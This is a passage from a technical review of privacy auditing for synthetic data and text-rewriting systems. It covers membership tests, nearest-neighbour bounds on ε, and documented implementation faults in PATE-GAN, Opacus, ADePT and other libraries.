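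The same share gives a lower bound on ε. Under a budget with δ = 0, the release can raise the odds that a given record was used by a factor of at most e^ε. The expected share of matches from used records is therefore at most p/(p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)), and solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln(share/(1 − share)) − ln(p/(1 − p))

With a fair coin, the last term is zero.

For example, Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma language model, without differential privacy, on half of the Finance dataset, a collection of 55,940 invented financial documents. They then sampled 100,000 synthetic documents from the model.

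1. The synthetic documents contained 763 rare identifiers from the real data, of which 492 belonged to used records and 271 to held-out ones. The raw share is 64.5%.
2. The allowance for chance is 5.5 percentage points, which leaves a certified share of 0.59. The allowance would have been 4.4 points if every match had belonged to a different record.
3. Since 0.59 exceeds 0.5, the auditor rejects zero learning. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a billion releases.
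4. The lower bound on ε is ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36.

The evidence that the model leaked something is very strong, but the bound is small because many of the matches were coincidences. Amin and colleagues put these coincidental matches, or phantoms, at over 35% of the total, which is the share of matches that were with held-out records. The true proportion is probably about twice as high. The coin flip makes the used and held-out records alike, so roughly 271 of the 492 matches with used records would have occurred anyway. The other 220 or so identifiers are in the synthetic data because the model trained on them, but the test cannot show which of the 492 they are.

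Word sequences produce more matches but not always more evidence. A copied passage of 20 words contains 55 overlapping sequences of 11 to 20 words, which the formula has to discount. In rewritten comments from the New York Times website, 1,358 of 1,368 matching sequences came from used records, but the certified share was only 0.31 because a few comments supplied most of the matches. The formula gives those 1,368 matches the same weight as about three records with one match each.

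### The user-match test

In the second test, the auditor guesses whose data was used instead of counting features. Each person gets a score, such as the number of their rare identifiers in the release or the similarity between their text and the closest synthetic text. If the score passes a threshold, the auditor guesses that the person's data was used, and otherwise makes no guess. The auditor then converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε, as in a one-run audit of training with δ = 0. This test counts each person once, so a single heavily copied document can't dominate the result.

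Amin and colleagues argue that a realistic δ would change their bounds by at most 2δ. Their calculation covers the average share of matches, but not the rare release in which a permitted algorithm reveals many records at once. Accounting for such releases greatly lowered Steinke and colleagues' bound. An auditor who wants to refute a budget with a positive δ should use the stricter calculation that accounts for them.

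The table gives the user-match lower bounds on ε for each kind of feature.

| Method | Dataset | Identifiers | Word sequences | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | New York Times comments | 0 | 0.65 | 5.28 |
| Rewriting | Tweets | 0 | 1.29 | 5.01 |
| Rewriting | LinkedIn job adverts | 2.30 | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Rewriting | Finance | 0 | 2.04 | 0.25 |
| Rewriting | Panorama (invented online posts) | 1.65 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
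| Rewriting | Panorama+ (invented personal profiles) | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Finance | 0.65 | 3.24 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Panorama | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Panorama+ | 0 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 10 | Finance, Panorama and Panorama+ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Rewritten text

For the rewriting experiments, Amin and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite every used record without repeating exact sentences or including personal information. Companies commonly prepare text for release this way, but the method has no formal guarantee. The release contains a rewritten version of each used record but not of any held-out record.

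The model mostly followed the instruction about identifiers, but 121 rare identifiers survived in the rewritten job adverts, 116 of them from used records. The rewritten text leaked more through its meaning. One comment complained that FIFA had not punished Colombian football clubs with links to drug traffickers. Its closest synthetic record had different wording but named the same clubs and the same trafficker. For the New York Times comments, the similarity score had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.51 for the planted-sequence attack of Meeus and colleagues, which looks for neighbouring words and so fails when rewriting changes them.

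The bound of 5.28 is a lower bound, and the true ε may be far larger for a program that adds no privacy noise. Making 590 correct guesses without a mistake would establish about the same bound, so the number of guesses limits it as much as the leakage does.

Other evidence shows that rewriting alone protects poorly. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, removed the personal details from court judgments and Wikipedia biographies, then tried to trace each document back to its original by searching for its phrases. Asking a language model to rewrite the text eliminated only 40% to 50% of the phrases that pointed to a single original. They did much better by listing every phrase that occurs in too few documents and having the model rewrite them until none was left. Even then, an attacker who has the originals and compares meanings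 instead of phrases can link some documents.

Some rewriting programs do have a formal privacy budget. They use local differential privacy, in which each person's text is randomised before anyone collects it, and the guarantee covers replacing one text with any other. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these programs. In each of 10,000 trials, an attacker saw a rewritten text and guessed which of two originals it came from. This method relies on repeated trials rather than auditing one release, and it cannot produce an ε estimate above 7.54.

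The same stated ε gave very different results. Results for ADePT and DP-BART stayed close to zero even at a stated ε of 1,000 or more. At the same ε, DP-Prompt returned a customer review almost word for word, including the customer's plea not to share their name. One reason is that DP-Prompt's stated ε applies to each token, so a text of 20 tokens has a total ε 20 times as large, while the stated ε for ADePT and DP-BART covers the whole sentence.

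The near-zero results also do not show that ADePT and DP-BART added enough noise. Both turn a sentence into a list of numbers, add noise to the numbers and turn the result back into text. When Li and colleagues attacked the noisy numbers directly, the measured ε came close to the ceiling when the noise was weak. Much of the apparent protection came from the last step, which often produced text unrelated to the original. For DP-BART, the measured ε even fell when the stated ε rose from 1,000 to 2,500, because the program produced generic sentences.

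### Ordinary fine-tuning and DP-SGD

Amin and colleagues fine-tuned the same Gemma model with DP-SGD at ε = 10. The next table compares the identifier matches in this model's output with those from ordinary fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning, used / held-out | DP-SGD, used / held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 492 / 271 | 15 / 11 |
| Panorama | 39 / 16 | 1 / 2 |
| Panorama+ | 356 / 230 | 0 / 0 |

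After ordinary fine-tuning, the used records had a significant excess of matches in all three datasets. For word sequences on Finance, the paper gives a certified share of 0.827, but 11,942 of the 20,491 matches came from used records, a raw share of 0.58. The certified share can't exceed the raw share, so one of these figures must be wrong, and the feature-match bound of 1.56 calculated from the certified share is unreliable. The word sequences on Panorama have the same problem. It doesn't affect the bound of 3.24 in the earlier table, which comes from the user-match test and does not use the certified share.

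With DP-SGD, every lower bound on ε was zero, and Amin and colleagues conclude that this validates formal privacy protection. The result is consistent with the guarantee, since a generator with ε = 10 may leak much less than its budget allows. But the test could not have contradicted the guarantee, because even the highest bounds it could have given were well below 10. If all 26 identifier matches on Finance had come from used records, the bound would have been 0.97, with the same allowance for chance. If all 13,693 matching word sequences had, it would have been about 2.5.

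The user-match test could not have certified ε = 10 on this dataset either, because that takes about 66,000 correct guesses with no errors and the generator used only about 28,000 Finance documents. Even if a bug had exposed all of them, the highest possible bound would have been 9.1.

The small number of matches also has more than one explanation. DP-SGD reduced matches with held-out people too, from 271 to 11 on Finance and from 230 to none on Panorama+. These people's data was never used in training, so reduced memorisation cannot explain this drop. The private model evidently wrote fewer realistic identifiers of any kind, so the test had few matches to count.

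Matching can also miss leakage that a stronger attack would find. On Panorama, after ordinary fine-tuning, Amin and colleagues' word-sequence attack on the text had an AUC of 0.53, while an attack on the model's probabilities had 0.62. Attacks on the text alone also differ in strength. In the Enron audit by Mitchell and colleagues, an attack that trained a second model on the synthetic emails found far more leakage than one that used word pairs.

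One baseline result does not fit the zeros. Amin and colleagues ran the attack of Meeus and colleagues with 500 planted and 500 held-back canaries. On Panorama+, its AUC was 0.56 for the model trained with DP-SGD, about three standard errors above chance. This contradicts an appendix to the Amin paper, which states that every attack on the DP-SGD models fell to chance.

An AUC of 0.56 does not violate the budget. If the leakage has the Gaussian shape, this AUC corresponds to μ ≈ 0.21, or an ε of about 0.8 at δ = 0.00001. However, it weakens the case that the zeros mean there was no leakage, because it comes from the one dataset where the other tests had no matches.

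The signal may not come from memorisation. The baseline had the same AUC of 0.56 on Panorama+ after ordinary fine-tuning, although privacy noise should have lowered the private model's AUC. If both models trained on the same 500 canaries, and these happened to be easier to predict than the other 500, both would show the same excess over 0.5. Repeating the experiment with a new random split would test this explanation.

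### The nearest-neighbour audit

These bounds have ceilings because each guess answers a yes-or-no question. Even if a guarantee of ε = 5 holds, an attacker can be right up to 99.3% of the time, so a correct guess is weak evidence against the guarantee. Chourasia, Zhao and Javaid (2025), in *One-Run Privacy Auditing for Structured Generative and Foundation Models*, calculate that a million guesses, all correct, certify an ε of only about 12.7. They replace the question "was this record used?" with "where is this record?", which has far more possible answers.

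One audit is for tables whose columns a program has converted to numbers. The auditor creates m records by drawing every value at random between 0 and 1, trains the generator on them, and samples n synthetic records. The auditor then measures the distance from each random record to its nearest synthetic record and adds up the distances. The audit uses no held-out records and instead compares this total with the totals that other random positions for the m records could have given.

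Suppose a planted record has a single column, and one synthetic record lands within 0.001 of it. Without leakage, the chance of this is at most 0.002. Under a replacement budget of ε with δ = 0, the release can raise the probability of any location by a factor of at most e^ε, so the chance is at most 0.002 · e^ε. This chance can reach 5% only if ε is at least ln 25, or about 3.2. A single correct yes-or-no guess would not establish any positive lower bound on ε.

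The evidence is much stronger when records have more columns. If the record has 60 columns and one of 1,000 synthetic records comes within 0.1 of it in every column, the same reasoning gives an ε of at least 86. A generator that had not memorised the record would almost never produce such a close match.

The general formula handles many records together. If d is the number of columns and ν the sum of the distances, then with 95% confidence

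ε ≥ ln[ (Γ(d/2)/Γ(d)) · (0.05 · (md)!)^(1/m) / (2π^(d/2) · n · ν^d) ]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The bound rises as the distances shrink, and has no fixed ceiling.

Chourasia and colleagues tested six generators with 100 planted records, 60 columns and 1,000 synthetic records. With 100 planted records, perfect yes-or-no guesses could certify a lower bound on ε of at most 3.5.

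| Generator | Type | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | Adversarial networks | 0 |
| CTAB-GAN+ | Adversarial networks | 0.04 |
| ARF | Decision trees | 2.26 |
| TabDiff | Diffusion model | 2.36 |
| TVAE | Autoencoder | 4.42 |
| Tabula | Language model | 57.53 |

Tabula evidently reproduced the planted records closely. But Chourasia and colleagues trained every generator on the 100 random records alone, for up to 2,000 passes, which makes memorisation much more likely than training on a table of thousands of real people would. The figures therefore show what the audit can detect, not how much these generators leak in normal use.

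A bound of zero is again hard to interpret. By the formula, the bound rises above zero only if the average distance in this experiment falls below about 1.7, but unrelated random records would usually be more than 2 apart. A generator could therefore place its synthetic records noticeably too close to the planted ones and still get a bound of zero.

The audit is also of limited use for private generators. Its theorem covers only budgets with δ = 0, which Gaussian noise cannot satisfy at any finite ε. A large result for a generator that uses DP-SGD or Gaussian counts would therefore not refute its stated (ε, δ) pair. None of the six generators had a privacy guarantee, so the audit's performance on private ones is unknown. The higher ceiling also helps only if the generator reproduces whole records. The reconstruction attacks by Golob and colleagues recovered little more from private tabular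 generators as ε rose beyond 10.

### Conditions for a valid result

The held-out tests depend on a random split. Amin and colleagues point out that an existing validation set can serve as the held-out group, but only if it was chosen at random. If the held-out records are the most recent ones, for example, the synthetic data may resemble the older group because both describe the same years. The split also has to keep each person's documents together. Otherwise, a phone number leaked from a used document may count as a phantom because it also appears in a held-out one.

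Holding out half of the data leaves less for the generator, but holding out less weakens the audit. Suppose the Finance audit had used 90% of the documents and found the same 763 matches with the same allowance for chance. If the generator had learned nothing, 90% of the matches would be expected to fall on used records. Even if all of them did, the bound would be only 0.65, compared with 2.85 for an even split.

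The auditor should choose the features, their rarity and the score threshold before looking at which records the generator used. Requiring a feature to belong to exactly one person usually gives the most matches. Amin and colleagues found fewer matches, and looser bounds, for features that several people share. Reporting the best of several tests also inflates the result. The bound of 5.28 is the highest of 18 for rewritten text, each with a 5% chance of error. If it came from 590 correct guesses in a row, dividing the permitted error by 18 would lower it to about 4.6. The conclusion would still hold, but one based on a bound of 0.2 might not.

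A test on a single release also provides little information about any one person, because it averages over everyone with a rare feature. As the privacy blog *Ted is writing things* explains, a tester who wants to choose the target, such as an outlier, has to run the whole generator many times.

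## Cases where leakage exceeded the stated budget

Most audits of private generators measure less leakage than the budget allows. In the following cases, researchers either measured more or proved that the stated ε was wrong. The 2024 audit of six tabular generators found violations in versions of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN.

### PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) trains its generator using noisy votes from teacher classifiers. Each teacher sees a separate group of real records, so one person can change only one teacher's vote on whether an artificial record looks real. A student classifier learns only from the noisy votes, and the generator learns only from the student. A privacy accountant stops the training when the budget runs out.

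In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) audited six public implementations of PATE-GAN, three of them released by members of the original team. They set ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, trained each implementation 1,000 times with a target record and 1,000 times without it, and attacked only the synthetic data. One experiment used a worst-case dataset of four identical records and a target that differed from them in every column, and the other used a medical table of 858 patients and a real patient who was unlike the rest. The empirical ε was far above 1 for all six implementations in both experiments. Only 400 runs with the target and 400 without it were left for the final count, so even a perfect attack could not have shown an ε above about 4.7.

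The researchers then read the code and logged which records each teacher received. They found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs.

| Implementation | Privacy faults |
|---|---|
| Original release, 2019 | No teachers and no accounting, so one classifier sees all the data; a wrong operator in the noise formula; unprotected column ranges and class counts |
| Updated release, 2021 | All teachers receive the same group of records; too little noise on the votes; unprotected column ranges |
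| Synthcity | Every teacher eventually sees all the data; the accountant understates ε; unprotected column ranges |
| Alan Turing Institute | No teachers and no accounting; multiplication instead of division in the noise formula |
| Borealis AI | The accountant omits a logarithm; unprotected column ranges |
| SmartNoise | The accountant omits a logarithm |

The error in the last row does not explain the leak, because omitting the logarithm makes the accountant overstate ε, so the program should stop too early and leak less than its stated budget allows. SmartNoise also protects its column ranges, yet its measured ε was far above 1. Ganev and colleagues suspect the published privacy analysis of PATE-GAN, which departs from the theorem it relies on. The analysis omits one of the theorem's conditions and uses a noise parameter where the theorem calls for its inverse. It also calculates a privacy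 loss that depends on how strongly the teachers agree, so the stopping point can reveal something about the data. Nobody has yet shown which of these departures causes the leak.

Some of PATE-GAN's published performance also came from information that the privacy budget did not cover. The 2019 code could copy the exact class counts of the real data. Its synthetic data fell an average of 25% short of the published accuracy without these counts and 3% short with them. On a table of credit card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, using the counts raised the classifiers' average AUC for detecting fraud from 0.50 to 0.88.

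Ganev and colleagues reported the faults to the developers in June 2024, with the relevant lines of code and possible fixes. By February 2025, nobody had fixed any of them, although Synthcity and SmartNoise each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

### Column ranges read from the data

Generators based on marginals need a limited number of values per column, so they sort continuous numbers into bins. Binning requires each column's minimum and maximum, and many programs read these from the private table.

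Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, used a dataset of 4,898 wines to test the effect of reading each column's range directly from the data. Their target wine had a value of 289 in one column, where the next highest was 146.5, and 440 in another, where the next highest was 366.5. When the range is read this way and the target is absent, no synthetic value in the first column can exceed 146.5. If the target is present, about half of the column's 20 equal-width bins lie above 146.5, and the privacy noise puts some synthetic wines in them. A single synthetic value of 200 therefore reveals that the target was in the data, however much noise the generator adds to its counts.

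The researchers ran PrivBayes and MST at ε = 1, with another ε = 1 for pre-processing, and tested four binning methods. They used the attack by Stadler and colleagues, which uses each synthetic column's minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. When the ranges were taken from the data, the attack was almost always right for both generators and all four binning methods. A valid add/remove budget of ε = 2 would have capped its AUC at 0.88.

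They then tried two repairs. The first supplied a fixed range that did not depend on whether the target was present. The second estimated the range privately by counting the values in bins of exponentially increasing width, adding noise to the counts, and taking the outermost bins that passed a threshold. An extreme value raises only one count, by one, so the noise can hide it. Both repairs reduced the attack to chance, except when a fixed range was combined with k-means binning.

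The attack stayed near chance even when the researchers raised both budgets to 100, but this does not show that ε = 100 is safe. The attack was also near chance, at every budget tested, against a wine that was unusual but inside the range of the others. As Ganev and colleagues acknowledge, it detects little besides leaked ranges.

The private repair lowered the usefulness of the synthetic data by only about 4% on average in *The Importance of Being Discrete* (Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025), a study of around 200,000 trained generators. Choosing a better binning method and number of bins improved usefulness by 9% to 44%, depending on the generator. A public codebook is better than the private repair because it uses none of the budget, provided its maker did not look up the extremes in the private table.

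### Dividing by the batch size

DP-SGD usually divides its noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size, which is the number of records N times the sampling rate q. Standard accounting treats this division as post-processing. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) correct this assumption in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*. Under an add/remove budget, N is private. Neighbouring datasets have N and N + 1 records, so the program divides by a different number for each.

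The division changes the size of the noise. Each coordinate of the update has noise with a standard deviation of σC/(Nq) for one dataset and σC/((N + 1)q) for the other. The difference is one part in N, far too small to see in one coordinate, but an update has one coordinate for every model parameter. An attacker who measures the noise level over n coordinates can estimate it with a relative error of about 1/√(2n). The division alone therefore gives the attacker, in each step, roughly

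μ ≈ √(2n)/N

This expression does not contain σ, so adding more noise does not help. For a model with 1.5 million parameters and 60,000 training images, μ is about 0.03 per step. Over 2,500 steps it grows to about 1.4, which corresponds to an ε of nearly 7 at δ = 0.00001. This excludes the leakage that the accounting already covers. The attacker has to know both candidate datasets and see every update, which the proof for DP-SGD allows.

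Recent versions of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, round the expected batch size down to a whole number and use it as a divisor. With q = 0.005, the divisor is 299 for 59,999 records and 300 for 60,000. The noise then differs by one part in 300, and a single step gives μ ≈ 5.7, enough to tell the datasets apart almost every time. For most other sizes, adding one record leaves the divisor unchanged and the standard accounting holds, but the failure at sizes like these refutes the stated guarantee.

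Wang and colleagues audited four training methods (DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage) and found that all four leaked more than their claimed guarantees allowed. The experiments compared one training step on four records with one on five, using a noise multiplier of 10 and 10,000 trials per result. These settings make the gap as visible as possible, because heavy noise makes the claimed guarantee strict but doesn't change the difference in the divisor. For three of the methods, the researchers used an older version of Opacus that matched the published description, so they did not test exactly the code those teams had used.

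The audits prove that the accounting is wrong for these algorithms, but at a dataset size that nobody uses to train a model. For 60,000 images, the researchers rely on theory, which still gives a noticeably weaker guarantee than claimed for the methods that divide by the expected batch size. DPSUR divides by the actual size of each batch, and its limit stayed close to the claimed one.

An earlier audit of Opacus measured an ε of about 2.5 on a small dataset, where the software reported about 1.2. The two values agreed on large datasets, but the audit used updates with few coordinates, which would hide the gap there. A user reported the problem to the developers in 2023, and it was still there in early 2026.

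The flaw reveals the exact number of records, which helps only an attacker who already knows what that number would be without the target. It seriously undermines the stated guarantee but poses little risk to most people in the data. The maker can easily fix it by dividing by a fixed public number or by stating a replacement budget, which compares datasets of the same size.

### Shuffled batches

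Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis in which Chua and colleagues found that some DP-SGD programs shuffle the data into batches but report the guarantee for random sampling.

Suppose training makes one pass over the data in 100 batches, and an attacker plants a gradient of full length C in a position where all other gradients are zero. With random sampling at a rate of 1%, the target misses all 100 batches with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, so no attack can catch more than about 63% of members at a very low false-positive rate. With shuffling, the target is always in exactly one batch. If the noise multiplier is 0.2 and the attacker flags any run in which the noisy sum at that position exceeds 0.8C in any batch, the attack catches 84% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

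Real training runs use much more noise, and the size of the gap then depends on the noise, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. Developers can avoid the problem by sampling batches the way the proof assumes, or by using privacy accounting designed for shuffled batches.

### ADePT

In 2021, Krishna and colleagues published ADePT, one of the text-rewriting programs that Li and colleagues later compared. ADePT limits the norm of the vector that represents a text, then adds Laplace noise to the vector. Its developers reported good results on downstream tasks under strict privacy budgets.

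Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, proved that ADePT is not differentially private because it adds too little noise. Laplace noise has to match the largest possible change in the list of numbers receiving the noise, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in its entries, but ADePT limits the list's straight-line length instead. For a list of d numbers, the sum can be √d times the straight-line length, so a list of 36 numbers needs six times as much noise and a list of 1,024 needs 32 times as much. Habernal puts the error at a factor of at least six for a very small system. Since ε is inversely proportional to Laplace noise, a stated ε of 1 would actually be 6 or more. He also calculates that up to 100% of the texts in a dataset could lack the promised protection, and he concludes that the published results are unsubstantiated.

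The open-source framework *DP-Rewrite* (2022) includes a corrected version of ADePT. The correction seems to badly degrade the rewritten text. In the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, ADePT at ε = 1,000 rewrote a customer's remark about a heating oil supplier as "zoo retired results now package counts comeback such because".

Nobody appears to have disproved the privacy claim of any later text-rewriting system in the same way. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) calls the results of one later system, DP-VAE, surprisingly good for such strict budgets, but identifies no error in it.

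### Twelve software libraries

The cases above came to light one at a time. For *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Tudor Cebere and colleagues built a general test and applied it to 12 open-source libraries:

1. The tester runs the program on one dataset and records the input and output of every step that adds noise.
2. The tester runs it on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, and makes each noisy step return the output recorded in the first run.
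3. Everything outside the noisy steps should now be identical in both runs. If it is not, private data has reached a part of the program that the budget does not cover.
4. The tester compares the two inputs to each noisy step. If they lie further apart than the program declares, the noise is too small.

The test needs two runs instead of thousands, and it identifies the faulty step. It found 13 violations, even though the team stopped at the first fault in each program. SmartNoise limited extreme values but then mistakenly calculated a covariance matrix from the original ones. Synthcity's PrivBayes added no noise under one setting. MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine used its privacy budget twice on some columns but counted it once. JAM, a generator in the Private-PGM package, assumed that one person could change a score by only half the true maximum. JAM's original research code had the right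 number, so the error probably arose when a developer moved the code.

The test also showed that the AIM and PrivBayes programs in the dpmm library read column ranges from the private data if the user supplies none. Ganev and colleagues used dpmm for their tight audit of MST and AIM and described the library as having no known violations. Their measurement is still credible. Ranges read from the data would have exposed their target in every run, and they found far less leakage, so the ranges must have been fixed in advance.

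The method cannot certify a program as correct. It can miss a fault that appears only on datasets the tester did not try, and someone has to mark the noisy steps in the code by hand. The first version of the test also relies on each noisy step working as declared, so Cebere and colleagues added a second version that samples from each step separately and estimates its true privacy loss.

### Causes and the tests that reveal them

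| Cause | Examples | Tests that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-dependent pre-processing or control flow | Column ranges and categories, class counts, division by the private dataset size | Release-only attack on a record with a unique or extreme value, for ranges and categories; record and replay |
| Randomness | Reused random seed in Synthcity's DPWGAN, floating-point errors in MST code | Running the program twice and comparing the noise, for seeds; specialised attacks, for floating-point errors |
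| Sensitivity or noise scale | JAM, SmartNoise's covariance matrix, the 2021 PATE-GAN release | Record and replay; tight white-box audit |
| Sampling | Shuffled batches | Reading the code that forms the batches; audit of at least one full pass over the data |
| Faulty proof | ADePT, and possibly PATE-GAN's published analysis | Checking the proof; tight audit of the noisy values |
| Budget arithmetic | Synthcity's PATE-GAN accountant, MOSTLY AI | Measuring the cost of each step and comparing the total with the reported ε |

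An audit of a single training step cannot detect shuffling, because each record has the same chance of being in any one batch whether or not the data are shuffled. The two-run audit by Nasr and colleagues would miss this fault for the same reason. The earlier audits of DP-SGD with planted gradients used the noisy sum before the division, so they could not detect the problem Wang and colleagues describe.

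### Why ordinary attack scores miss these faults

Developers typically run an attack on many records, report the average AUC and treat a value near 0.5 as reassuring. This average can miss even a large error in the noise. Suppose a generator with Gaussian noise has a stated budget of ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001 but adds only half the noise it needs. Its μ is 0.54 instead of 0.27, and its true ε is about 2.2. The best possible attack has an AUC of 0.65, which is below the general cap of 0.73 for ε = 1, so a developer who compares the two would see nothing wrong. Only an auditor who knows the noise is Gaussian and therefore uses the lower cap of 0.58 could find the error this way.

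An average AUC also hides faults that affect very few records, such as a column range that exposes only the person with the highest value.

In text systems, the step that turns noisy numbers back into words can hide an error, as it hid most of ADePT's leakage in the tests by Li and colleagues. Because the noise was six times too small, a stated ε of 100 was actually 600, but an attack on the text would probably have found no leakage at either level.

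Code review and proof checking found some of these faults first because they compare a program with the assumptions of its proof, and a broken assumption can be obvious even when its statistical effect is small. A single line of code can show that a program shuffles its data. Habernal found the error in ADePT by working through the proof. Before Wang and colleagues analysed and audited the practice of dividing by the expected batch size, Christian Lebeda and co-authors had pointed out that it could break the guarantee.

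Review can also miss faults. An expert panel passed the competition version of DPWGAN despite an error in its early stopping, and the PATE-GAN code had been public for five years when Ganev and colleagues audited it. Stadler and colleagues showed with an attack in 2022 that the original version of PATE-GAN leaked more than its stated budget allowed, but they did not look for the cause. The attacks have also demonstrated a leak in SmartNoise's version, but no one has yet found its cause by reading the code.
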